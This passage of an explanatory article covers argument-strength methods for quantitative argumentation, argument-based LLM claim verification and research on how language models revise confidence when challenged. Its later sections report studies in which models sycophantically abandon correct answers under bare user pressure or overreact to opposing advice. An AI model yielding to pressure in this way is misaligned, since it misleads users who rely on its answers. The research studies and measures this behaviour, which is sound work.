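With a base rate of 0.5, a system with no evidence and a system with ten trials for a drug and ten against it both have a probability of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.09. One more favourable trial raises the first system's probability to 0.67 and the second's only to 0.52. The opinion therefore records a difference in the weight of evidence that the probability alone does not show. The counts are meaningful only if the observations are independent, since counting the same trial twice would make the system too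 certain.

A proper scoring rule can grade only the single probability, but the amount of belief left uncommitted helps in deciding whether to look for more evidence.

### Strengths in argument graphs

Real debates contain objections to objections. Researchers in computational argumentation represent these debates as argument graphs, in which each argument has a numerical strength and is linked to others by attack or support. These graphs are usually called quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks.

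Each argument starts with a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before anyone responds to it. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes this score as the argument's intrinsic plausibility. An aggregation function combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to raise or lower the base score. In a graph without loops, a program starts with the arguments that nobody has answered and works towards the main claim.

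Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced DF-QuAD, a common method, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It combines attackers of strengths v₁, v₂, … into a single strength, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and does the same for supporters. If the attack is stronger than the support by d, a claim with base score b ends at b(1 − d). If the support is stronger by d, it ends at b + (1 − b)d. A claim with base score 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.5 therefore ends at 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40.

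The quadratic energy method subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' to get a net value n, then calculates E = n²/(1 + n²). When the attackers are stronger, the claim's final score is b(1 − E), where b is its base score. In the example, b is 0.8 and n is −0.5, so E is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the final score is 0.64. The weighted h-categoriser, whose formula appears in *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022), handles only attacks. It divides the base score by 1 plus the attackers' total strength, which gives 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53.

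The table adds two other methods, MLP-based and Euler-based. In every case, the claim has a base score of 0.8 and each other argument has a base score of 0.5. In the last column, another argument attacks the attacker.

| Method | One attacker | Two attackers | One attacker, with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
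| MLP-based | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Euler-based | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

A program that calls claims true above 0.5 would therefore reject this claim after one objection under DF-QuAD and accept it under the other four methods. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, also criticise existing methods for giving very different results. In their example debate about AI and employment, the main claim has a base score of 0.5, its attacker has 0.9, and its two supporters have 0.1 and 0.2. They report final strengths from 0.19 under DF-QuAD to 0.62 under the MLP-based method. But their own formula for the MLP-based method gives 0.35, so all four methods in the example weaken the claim, to between 0.19 and 0.41.

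Argument graphs represent undercutting as an attack on a supporter. If a claim has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter with a score of 0.8, DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.90. An attack of 0.5 on the supporter lowers the claim to 0.70, and an attack of 1 lowers it to 0.50. As in probability theory, undercutting can remove support but cannot lower the claim below where it started. An attack of 0.9 on the claim itself, with the supporter left unattacked, would lower the claim to 0.45.

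### Why these strengths are not probabilities

The base scores and strengths run from 0 to 1, and *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a program that displays argument graphs, labels a claim's strength "final confidence". But these strengths don't have to obey the laws of probability. For example, "the drug halves admissions" and "the drug halves admissions and is safe" can be separate arguments, each with its own base score. If an attack lowers the first from 0.8 to 0.4 but nobody links that attack to the second, the second can stay at 0.7, even though a compound claim can't be more probable than any of its parts.

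The formulas also have no term for how arguments are related. If an AI system states one objection in two different ways, DF-QuAD counts them as two attackers and lowers the claim from 0.8 to 0.2 instead of 0.4. In probability theory, a paraphrase doesn't lower the claim further, because its probability is 1 once someone has made the original objection.

A base score can also mean different things. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives every argument in a speech a base score of 0.2 because this produced reasonable results in early tests. Other values made little difference to the paper's conclusions, but 0.2 is clearly not anyone's credence in the speeches. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), the base scores depend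 partly on the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words while it extracts arguments from a text. Such a score may reflect the model's confidence that a speaker made an argument rather than the quality of the argument.

Under DF-QuAD, a claim's strength can equal the probability that the claim survives attack. This happens when the graph is a tree containing only attacks and each argument is present independently with a probability equal to its base score. An argument survives if it is present and none of its attackers survives. In the example with one attacker, the claim survives with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the same as its DF-QuAD strength. This is not the probability that the claim is true, because a claim can be true even if every argument for it fails. The calculation is a simple case of probabilistic argumentation, which Alfano and colleagues contrast with argument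 strengths because it assigns probabilities to different possible graphs.

The MLP-based method is closest to ordinary updating on evidence. It converts the base score to log odds, adds the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. This is Bayes's rule if each strength is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An attack of 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.61, and an attack of 0.69 has a ratio of about 1/2, which lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.67. Under DF-QuAD, an attack of about 0.17 also lowers 0.8 to 0.67, but it lowers 0.5 to 0.42, whereas a likelihood ratio of 1/2 would lower it to 0.33. The likelihood ratio of a DF-QuAD attack therefore depends on the base score as well as the attack's strength.

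### Principles that separate the methods

Researchers compare the methods against principles that a reasonable method should satisfy. Some principles are so weak that nearly every method satisfies them. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called balance, under which a claim keeps its base score if its attackers and supporters are equally strong. The Euler-based, DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and MLP-based methods all satisfy it.

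Other principles do distinguish the methods. According to the weakening principle, a claim should lose strength if its attackers outweigh its supporters. DF-QuAD violates this when strengths reach 1. If a claim has two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1, the combined attack and combined support both equal 1 and cancel out, so the claim keeps its base score, whereas quadratic energy would halve it.

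Open-mindedness requires that enough evidence can bring a claim's strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The Euler-based method fails this requirement because a claim's strength can never fall below the square of its base score. A claim that starts at 0.8 stays at or above 0.64 however many objections it faces. The method also violates duality, which requires attack and support to have symmetric effects.

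Methods also differ in how they treat the number of objections. The weighted max-based method uses only the strongest objection, so a second one of equal strength has no effect. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) describes a card-based method that gives the number of objections priority over their quality. The max-based method is safer when objections are likely to paraphrase one another, while adding their strengths makes more sense when they are independent.

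Alfano and colleagues have another objection to adding strengths. If a claim has a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1, quadratic energy gives it a score of 0.2. Adding five supporters and five attackers of the same strength leaves the score at 0.2, because the net value is still −2. They think the claim's score should rise as the two sides become more evenly matched, and one of their new methods raises it to 0.9.

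Probability theory supports adding the strengths if the arguments are independent evidence. Starting from even odds, seven objections with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 each and five supporting arguments with a ratio of 4 each leave the odds at 1 to 16, the same as two objections alone. The proportion of supporting arguments matters more if the arguments share their evidence, or if each is a sample from a population, as when patients report whether a drug helped them.

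They also find it counterintuitive that no attack can lower a claim with a base score of 1 under the MLP-based method. But credences of 1 behave the same way under Bayes's rule. A developer who wants objections to be able to lower a claim's score should give it a base score below 1.

Strengths may also fail to settle when arguments form a loop. If two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other, repeatedly applying DF-QuAD switches both between 0 and 1 endlessly. With quadratic energy, both settle at about 0.68. In *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, Potyka (2019) found a trade-off between guaranteeing that strengths settle and allowing them to move far from the base scores. He also showed that updating strengths continuously, rather than in jumps, can avoid endless oscillation without this trade-off.

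The choice of method matters most when someone wants to know what would change a verdict. Kampik and colleagues search for changes to base scores that would produce a desired ranking of final strengths, preferring changes with a small total size. To lower the example claim from 0.8 to 0.5, a single attacker needs a strength of 0.375 under DF-QuAD, 0.60 under the h-categoriser and 0.77 under quadratic energy. No single attacker is strong enough under the other two methods.

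### Language models that argue before they judge

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) checks claims with argument graphs. A language model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it. In a separate prompt, the model rates how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 percent, and these ratings become the base scores. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength, and a program calls the claim true if the strength is above 0.5. A deeper version adds an argument for and an argument against each of the first two.

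The claim's own base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's stated confidence in the claim. In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a base score of 0.85 and the attacking argument has 0.70, so the support is stronger by 0.15. That difference would raise the claim from 0.5 to only 0.575. The reported strength is 0.75, which implies that the claim started at about 0.7.

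The table gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models with one argument on each side of a claim. The three sets of claims come from tests of common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), multi-step reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical knowledge (MedClaim). Half the claims in each set are true.

| | Direct answer | Stated confidence alone | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments plus stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
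| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Adding the arguments to the model's stated confidence raised accuracy by at most two points, and the arguments alone did clearly worse. Most of the system's accuracy therefore came from the confidence the model already had in the claim. Newer models might write and rate arguments better, but these results give no reason to expect that arguing alone makes verdicts more accurate.

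When a claim starts at a neutral score and has one argument on each side, the choice of method hardly matters for accuracy. Any method that satisfies balance and responds to the stronger side will classify the claim as true if the supporting argument has the higher score. Ties depend on the threshold rule. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several language models, describes the same kind of system but counts a strength of exactly 0.5 as true, while the original counts it as false.

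The graph's main advantage is that a user can see how the program reached its verdict and change it. In one case, the system wrongly called a claim false because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who noticed the argument's faulty reasoning could lower the score to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true. DF-QuAD guarantees that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an opposing argument never increases it. This guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so a mistaken user can make a right verdict wrong in the same way. The graph also doesn't explain why the model gave the argument a score of 0.9.

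*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of obtaining the arguments' base scores. Asking the model directly for a score gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method. The other methods derived scores from how much ten sampled responses agreed. When the claim started with a neutral score, some of these methods did no better than guessing, possibly because a model can produce similar bad arguments each time. The experiment used three fairly small models and one run per configuration.

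Zhou and colleagues also calculated Brier scores by treating each claim's final strength as a probability. Asking directly was best in 18 of the 36 configurations. These scores are harder to interpret than the accuracies, because DF-QuAD can keep strengths close to 0.5 when both sides have plausible arguments. If every true claim ended at 0.575 and every false one at 0.425, all the verdicts would be right, but the Brier score would be 0.18. A scorer should recalibrate strengths on claims with known answers before grading them as probabilities.

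Inference-time argumentation, a 2026 system from Freedman and colleagues, trains language models to write and rate the arguments. It allows any number of arguments on each side and calls a claim uncertain if its strength falls between two thresholds. The researchers report in the abstract that it outperformed earlier argument-based systems on two sets of claims and was competitive with models that answer directly.

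The training loss for the model that rates arguments is the squared difference between the claim's final strength and a target of 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. This is the distance version of the Brier score, so the best strength is the expected value of the target. The model that writes the arguments gets full reward whenever the claim's final strength is on the correct side of a threshold, which trains it to produce correct verdicts but doesn't make the strengths calibrated.

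Under DF-QuAD, a long debate can make a claim look uncertain even when every argument on one side is stronger than every argument on the other. For example, five supporting arguments of strength 0.5 combine to 0.97, and five attacking arguments of strength 0.6 combine to 0.99, so a claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.49. The quadratic energy model would lower it to 0.40. Training could compensate for this weakness in DF-QuAD by giving arguments lower base scores.

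An "uncertain" verdict can also have more than one cause. A claim with no arguments stays at 0.5, and so does a claim with an attacker and a supporter both at 0.9. The program calculates the combined attack and the combined support before subtracting one from the other, so it could display both numbers. A doctor could then see whether to look for evidence or to find out why the existing evidence conflicts.

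## How AI systems revise their confidence when challenged

In an argument graph, a formula determines how far an objection lowers a claim's strength, but a language model in conversation follows no such formula. When a user objects to its answer, the model may withdraw the answer, repeat it, or repeat it with less confidence. A scorer has to judge whether the model's confidence changed by the right amount, as well as whether its final answer is right.

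### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Many experiments measure only how often a model changes its answer. Suppose four systems face an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so Bayes's rule halves the odds on the claim. Each system calls a claim true if its credence is above 0.5.

| System | Credence before | Credence after | Bayes's rule gives | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
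| A | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 | Changed its mind |
| B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Stood firm |
| C | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.82 | Stood firm |
| D | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.43 | Stood firm |

System A was right to change its answer, and system B was right to keep its answer. System C lost almost five times as much confidence as the objection justified, and system D lost hardly any, but a scorer who counts changed answers would record both as having kept their answers. Counting changed answers is especially unsuitable for partial rebuttals, which should often lower a system's confidence without reversing its answer.

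### Three measures of a revision

The most direct measure is the change in a proper score. The scorer subtracts the Brier score after the objection from the score before it, so a positive result is an improvement. If a system moves from q₀ to q₁ when the evidence supports a credence of p, the expected improvement is

(q₀ − p)² − (q₁ − p)².

Revising improves the expected score by 0.029 for system A, 0.007 for B and 0.006 for D. It worsens C's by 0.088, so C would have done better to ignore the objection. The scorer needs an answer key and many claims, because a justified revision often makes an individual score worse. System B's claim, for example, still has an 82 percent chance of being true, and if it is true, revising worsens B's score from 0.01 to 0.03.

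When experimenters know how strong an objection is, they can divide the observed change in credence by the change that Bayes's rule requires. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a lower ratio means under-reaction, and a higher one means over-reaction. C's ratio is 4.8 and D's is 0.12. If d is the required change and k is the ratio, the expected improvement in the Brier score is d²k(2 − k). This is largest when k is 1 and falls to zero when k is 2, so a system that changes its credence by more than twice the required amount can expect a worse score than if it had not changed it.

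The third measure needs neither an answer key nor a known strength. A rational system cannot predict the direction of its own next revision, because if it expected further reading to make it more confident, it should already be more confident. Suppose it holds many claims at 0.8. Later evidence might raise three quarters of them to 0.9 and lower the rest to 0.5, but the average confidence has to stay at 0.8. Mathematicians call a sequence of confidences that behaves this way a martingale.

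*Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models. The prior is a model's confidence at the start of its output, and the posterior is its confidence at the end of its reasoning. The scorer plots the changes in credence against the priors and fits a straight line. A rational system's line has a slope of zero. A positive slope indicates belief entrenchment, in which high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A negative slope indicates over-reaction.

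*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) adds a test from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how much a system's credences move with how much its uncertainty falls. In the example above, the average squared movement is 0.03, and the average uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.13. If a system's credence keeps swinging between 0.8 and 0.5, the movement adds up but the uncertainty doesn't fall, which is a sign of over-reaction.

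Noise in a model's stated confidence makes it appear to over-react on both tests. If its real credence stays at 0.8 but it states 0.7 or 0.9 at random, its stated confidence tends to fall after a 0.9 and rise after a 0.7. Passing is also weak evidence of good judgement, since a system that never revises its confidence passes both tests. Neither test is suitable when experimenters send only objections, because a system that doesn't know this will predictably lose confidence even if it weighs every objection correctly.

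### Advice from another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models' revisions with those Bayes's rule prescribes. Google's open model Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it about a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. They said this model had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld its answer. In half of the conditions, they also hid Gemma's own first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx". They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

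When Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Bayes's rule lowers that confidence to 63 percent. A change 2.58 times as large lowers it to 37 percent, so the model switches to the adviser's answer. If the advice were as accurate as stated, a model that always overshot by this much would get a better expected Brier score by ignoring opposing advice.

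Gemma usually switched to the answer of an adviser who was right only 50 percent of the time when its initial confidence was below 0.77, even though such advice is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. For an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, an ideal observer would switch only when its initial confidence was below 0.60, but Gemma's threshold was 0.92. For an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, the ideal threshold is 0.70, and Gemma's was 0.96.

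The ratio does not explain why a model overshoots. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula from the economist David Grether that separates two causes. The formula multiplies the prior odds, raised to the power α, by the likelihood ratio, raised to the power β. Bayes's rule sets both powers to 1. In the example, the fall from 0.8 to 0.37 after the advice fits equally well a model that overweights new evidence (α = 1, β ≈ 2.3) and one that gives little weight to its earlier credence (α ≈ 0.2, β = 1). Experimenters can distinguish the two only by testing many starting credences.

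Gemma changed its mind after opposing advice 39 percent of the time when it could see its own first answer, compared with 85 percent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale standard to a similar situation, in which a model produces a series of answers and its belief should not shift systematically as the series grows. The table gives the average gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and that of an ideal observer.

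| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The gap at the bottom right is small because two large errors nearly cancel. Seeing its own answer boosted Gemma's confidence, but after subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. The boost disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, so it seems to come from a tendency to stick to its own answers.

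GPT-4o showed both biases too. The exact ratios depend on the assumption that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. This is doubtful because, according to the prompt, the adviser had been trained on the same data.

### Bare pressure and new evidence

Opposing advice with a stated accuracy justifies some loss of confidence, but users often object without giving a reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test the two situations separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to please the user. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When its first answer was wrong, they supplied a note supporting the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

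The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| | Abandoned a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer, reference note | Corrected a wrong answer, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence, though the two rates come from different questions and are not perfectly comparable. A user's disagreement is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since users are sometimes right, but it hardly justifies abandoning 70 percent of correct answers.

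Training models to resist pressure can also make them less likely to correct themselves. Ma and colleagues used preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two responses. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the training cut Llama 3.1's rate of yielding to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut the rate at which the model corrected itself after a reference note by 53.7 points.

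The training does not always cause this loss. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, it made Llama 3.1 both more resistant to pressure and more responsive to evidence. Across all models and datasets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and Ma and colleagues report a trade-off in 9 of those 12. Some of these trade-offs involve very small losses, such as a fall of 1.2 points for one version of the note alongside a rise of 5.0 points for the other.

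Training on both goals at once sometimes helped. On EX-FEVER, it cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 26.4 points while slightly increasing its corrections. But it reduced Llama 3.2's corrections after a reference note by 24.3 points. This may be partly because the two behaviours depend on overlapping parts of the network. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to justified revision.

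These results cover only changed answers, so a model whose confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.55 under pressure would count as having resisted if it kept its answer. Ma and colleagues cite BASIL, a framework that treats sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating and could in principle be used to measure such a drop.

### Repeated persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) challenged six models with up to four rounds of messages arguing for a false answer to a yes-or-no question. After each round, they checked the model's answer with a separate question, because a model may reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer. With no extra persuasion tactics, GPT-4o mini resisted on 84 percent of general-knowledge questions but only 43 percent of medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B resisted on less than 5 percent of either type.

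Asking the models to state their confidence lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Resistance fell from 88 to 62 percent for GPT-4o mini on questions about hate speech, but rose from 5 to 28 percent for Mistral 7B on medical questions. An evaluator who asks for confidence after each message may therefore be measuring different behaviour from what users see.

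Before a model changed its answer under challenge, its stated confidence had usually been falling for several rounds, from an initial average of 4.2 out of 5. Counting only changed answers would have missed this earlier decline.

Huang and colleagues also trained models on their own failures. GPT-4o mini's resistance, averaged over the datasets and tactics, rose from 60 to 99 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at about 13 percent. But every message in the experiment argued for a false answer, so a model that ignored all messages would have had a perfect score. This test would not reveal the loss of justified revision that Ma and colleagues observed.

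### Confidence in debate

In a debate, a model receives reasons to revise its answer as well as disagreement. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) tested Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When the two models disagreed, they criticised each other's reasoning, with at most two responses each. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2 to 89.4 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0 to 87.5 percent.

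The models' stated confidence was less sensible. It did not fall when a model defended its answer, and when a model switched to its opponent's answer, it was often more confident in that answer than it had been in its old one. The prompt told the first speaker to be confident, which probably explains part of this. But keeping an answer through a dispute was weak evidence that it was right. The models disagreed on about a quarter of the hardest questions and only 7 percent of the easiest, so a disagreement was a sign that the question was difficult.

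*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with one-sided advice. Claude Opus 4.5 argued either both sides or one assigned side of questions about little-known scientific developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. After one-sided advice they became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. If about half of the answers are right, extra confidence worsens the average Brier score unless it goes mainly to the right answers.

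The results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent after one-sided advice, and from 85.3 to 79.0 percent after debate, though the second fall could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew many of the facts already, so hearing good arguments for false statements could hurt its accuracy more than help it.

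### Over-reaction and under-reaction

Some of these findings suggest that models abandon their answers too easily, and others that they keep them too stubbornly. Kumaran and colleagues' results show that one model can do both, depending on whether it sees its own earlier answer. In a normal chat that answer is visible, and when Gemma could see its answer, it remained slightly overconfident on average even after opposing advice. The ratio of 2.58 alone therefore doesn't show that chatbots generally lose too much confidence when users disagree.

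The form of the challenge matters too. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 an accurate general view of the topic and others a mistaken one. The table shows how often each group chose the right statement.

| Assigned view | Before and after debate | Before and after one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| Mistaken | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved both groups of judges slightly towards their assigned view, while one-sided advice moved them away from it. This may be because a judge shown both sides can always find arguments for its existing view. But the prompt asked the judges to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong reasons, so some of the effect may be role-playing.

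Models came closest to Bayes's rule when given evidence instead of opinions. Cheng and colleagues used transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Models acting as the court received the evidence in three rounds, with the items favouring the prosecution either first or last. The large models did better than the smaller ones. Without instructions on how to update, they responded to the strength of the evidence, and its order had only a limited effect. Their credences also correlated moderately with Bayesian estimates in cases where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent.

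Correlation is a lenient standard, however, because a model that always changed its confidence by twice as much as it should could still have a high correlation with the right answers. The estimates also depend on another model's ratings of the evidence, although human raters largely agreed with those ratings.

The studies also measure confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, while Vamosi's models stated a percentage after a prompt that encouraged confidence. This choice affects calibration results even when nobody challenges the model. Most of the models are also small or older, so the numbers may not apply to current leading systems. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that whether a model overreacts or underreacts depends on the form of the challenge and on how much of its earlier answers the model is shown.

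### Testing partial rebuttals

Five of these experiments test full contradiction, in which the challenge supports a rival answer and the model has to choose between the two. Vamosi's debates also contain undercutting arguments. In one example, talent and effort had a correlation of −0.66 among students at elite institutions, and DeepSeek-R1 inferred that talent affects effort. Qwen3 replied that selecting only admitted students could produce the correlation by itself. But the models debated only when their answers differed, so the experiment could not show how a model responds to a flaw in its reasoning when its answer is still right.

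Cheng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing partial rebuttal. Many items of its trial evidence make guilt only somewhat more or less likely, and some concern a witness's reliability. In one robbery case, the alleged victim testified that she had not been drunk. But the models reported only a single credence in guilt, so the results do not show whether an objection to one part of a claim changed the models' confidence in that part.

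A fuller test would ask for a credence in each part of the sentence. In the earlier example of a drug said to reduce admissions and have no serious side effects, proof of serious side effects should raise the system's credence in reduced admissions from 0.7 to 0.875. If the drug does reduce admissions, the Brier score for that part improves from 0.09 to 0.02. A system that treated the objection as discrediting its whole answer might lower that credence to 0.3 and score 0.49. Both systems would give the full sentence a credence of 0, so a test that asked only about the full sentence would score them the same.

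Undercutting objections allow a simpler check, because undercutting alone should never lower a system's credence below what it would be without the disputed evidence. A scorer can therefore identify some over-reactions without knowing exactly how strong the objection is. To tell whether the system is responding to evidence or to pressure, the experimenter can repeat the test with a critic who merely says that the evidence is wrong.
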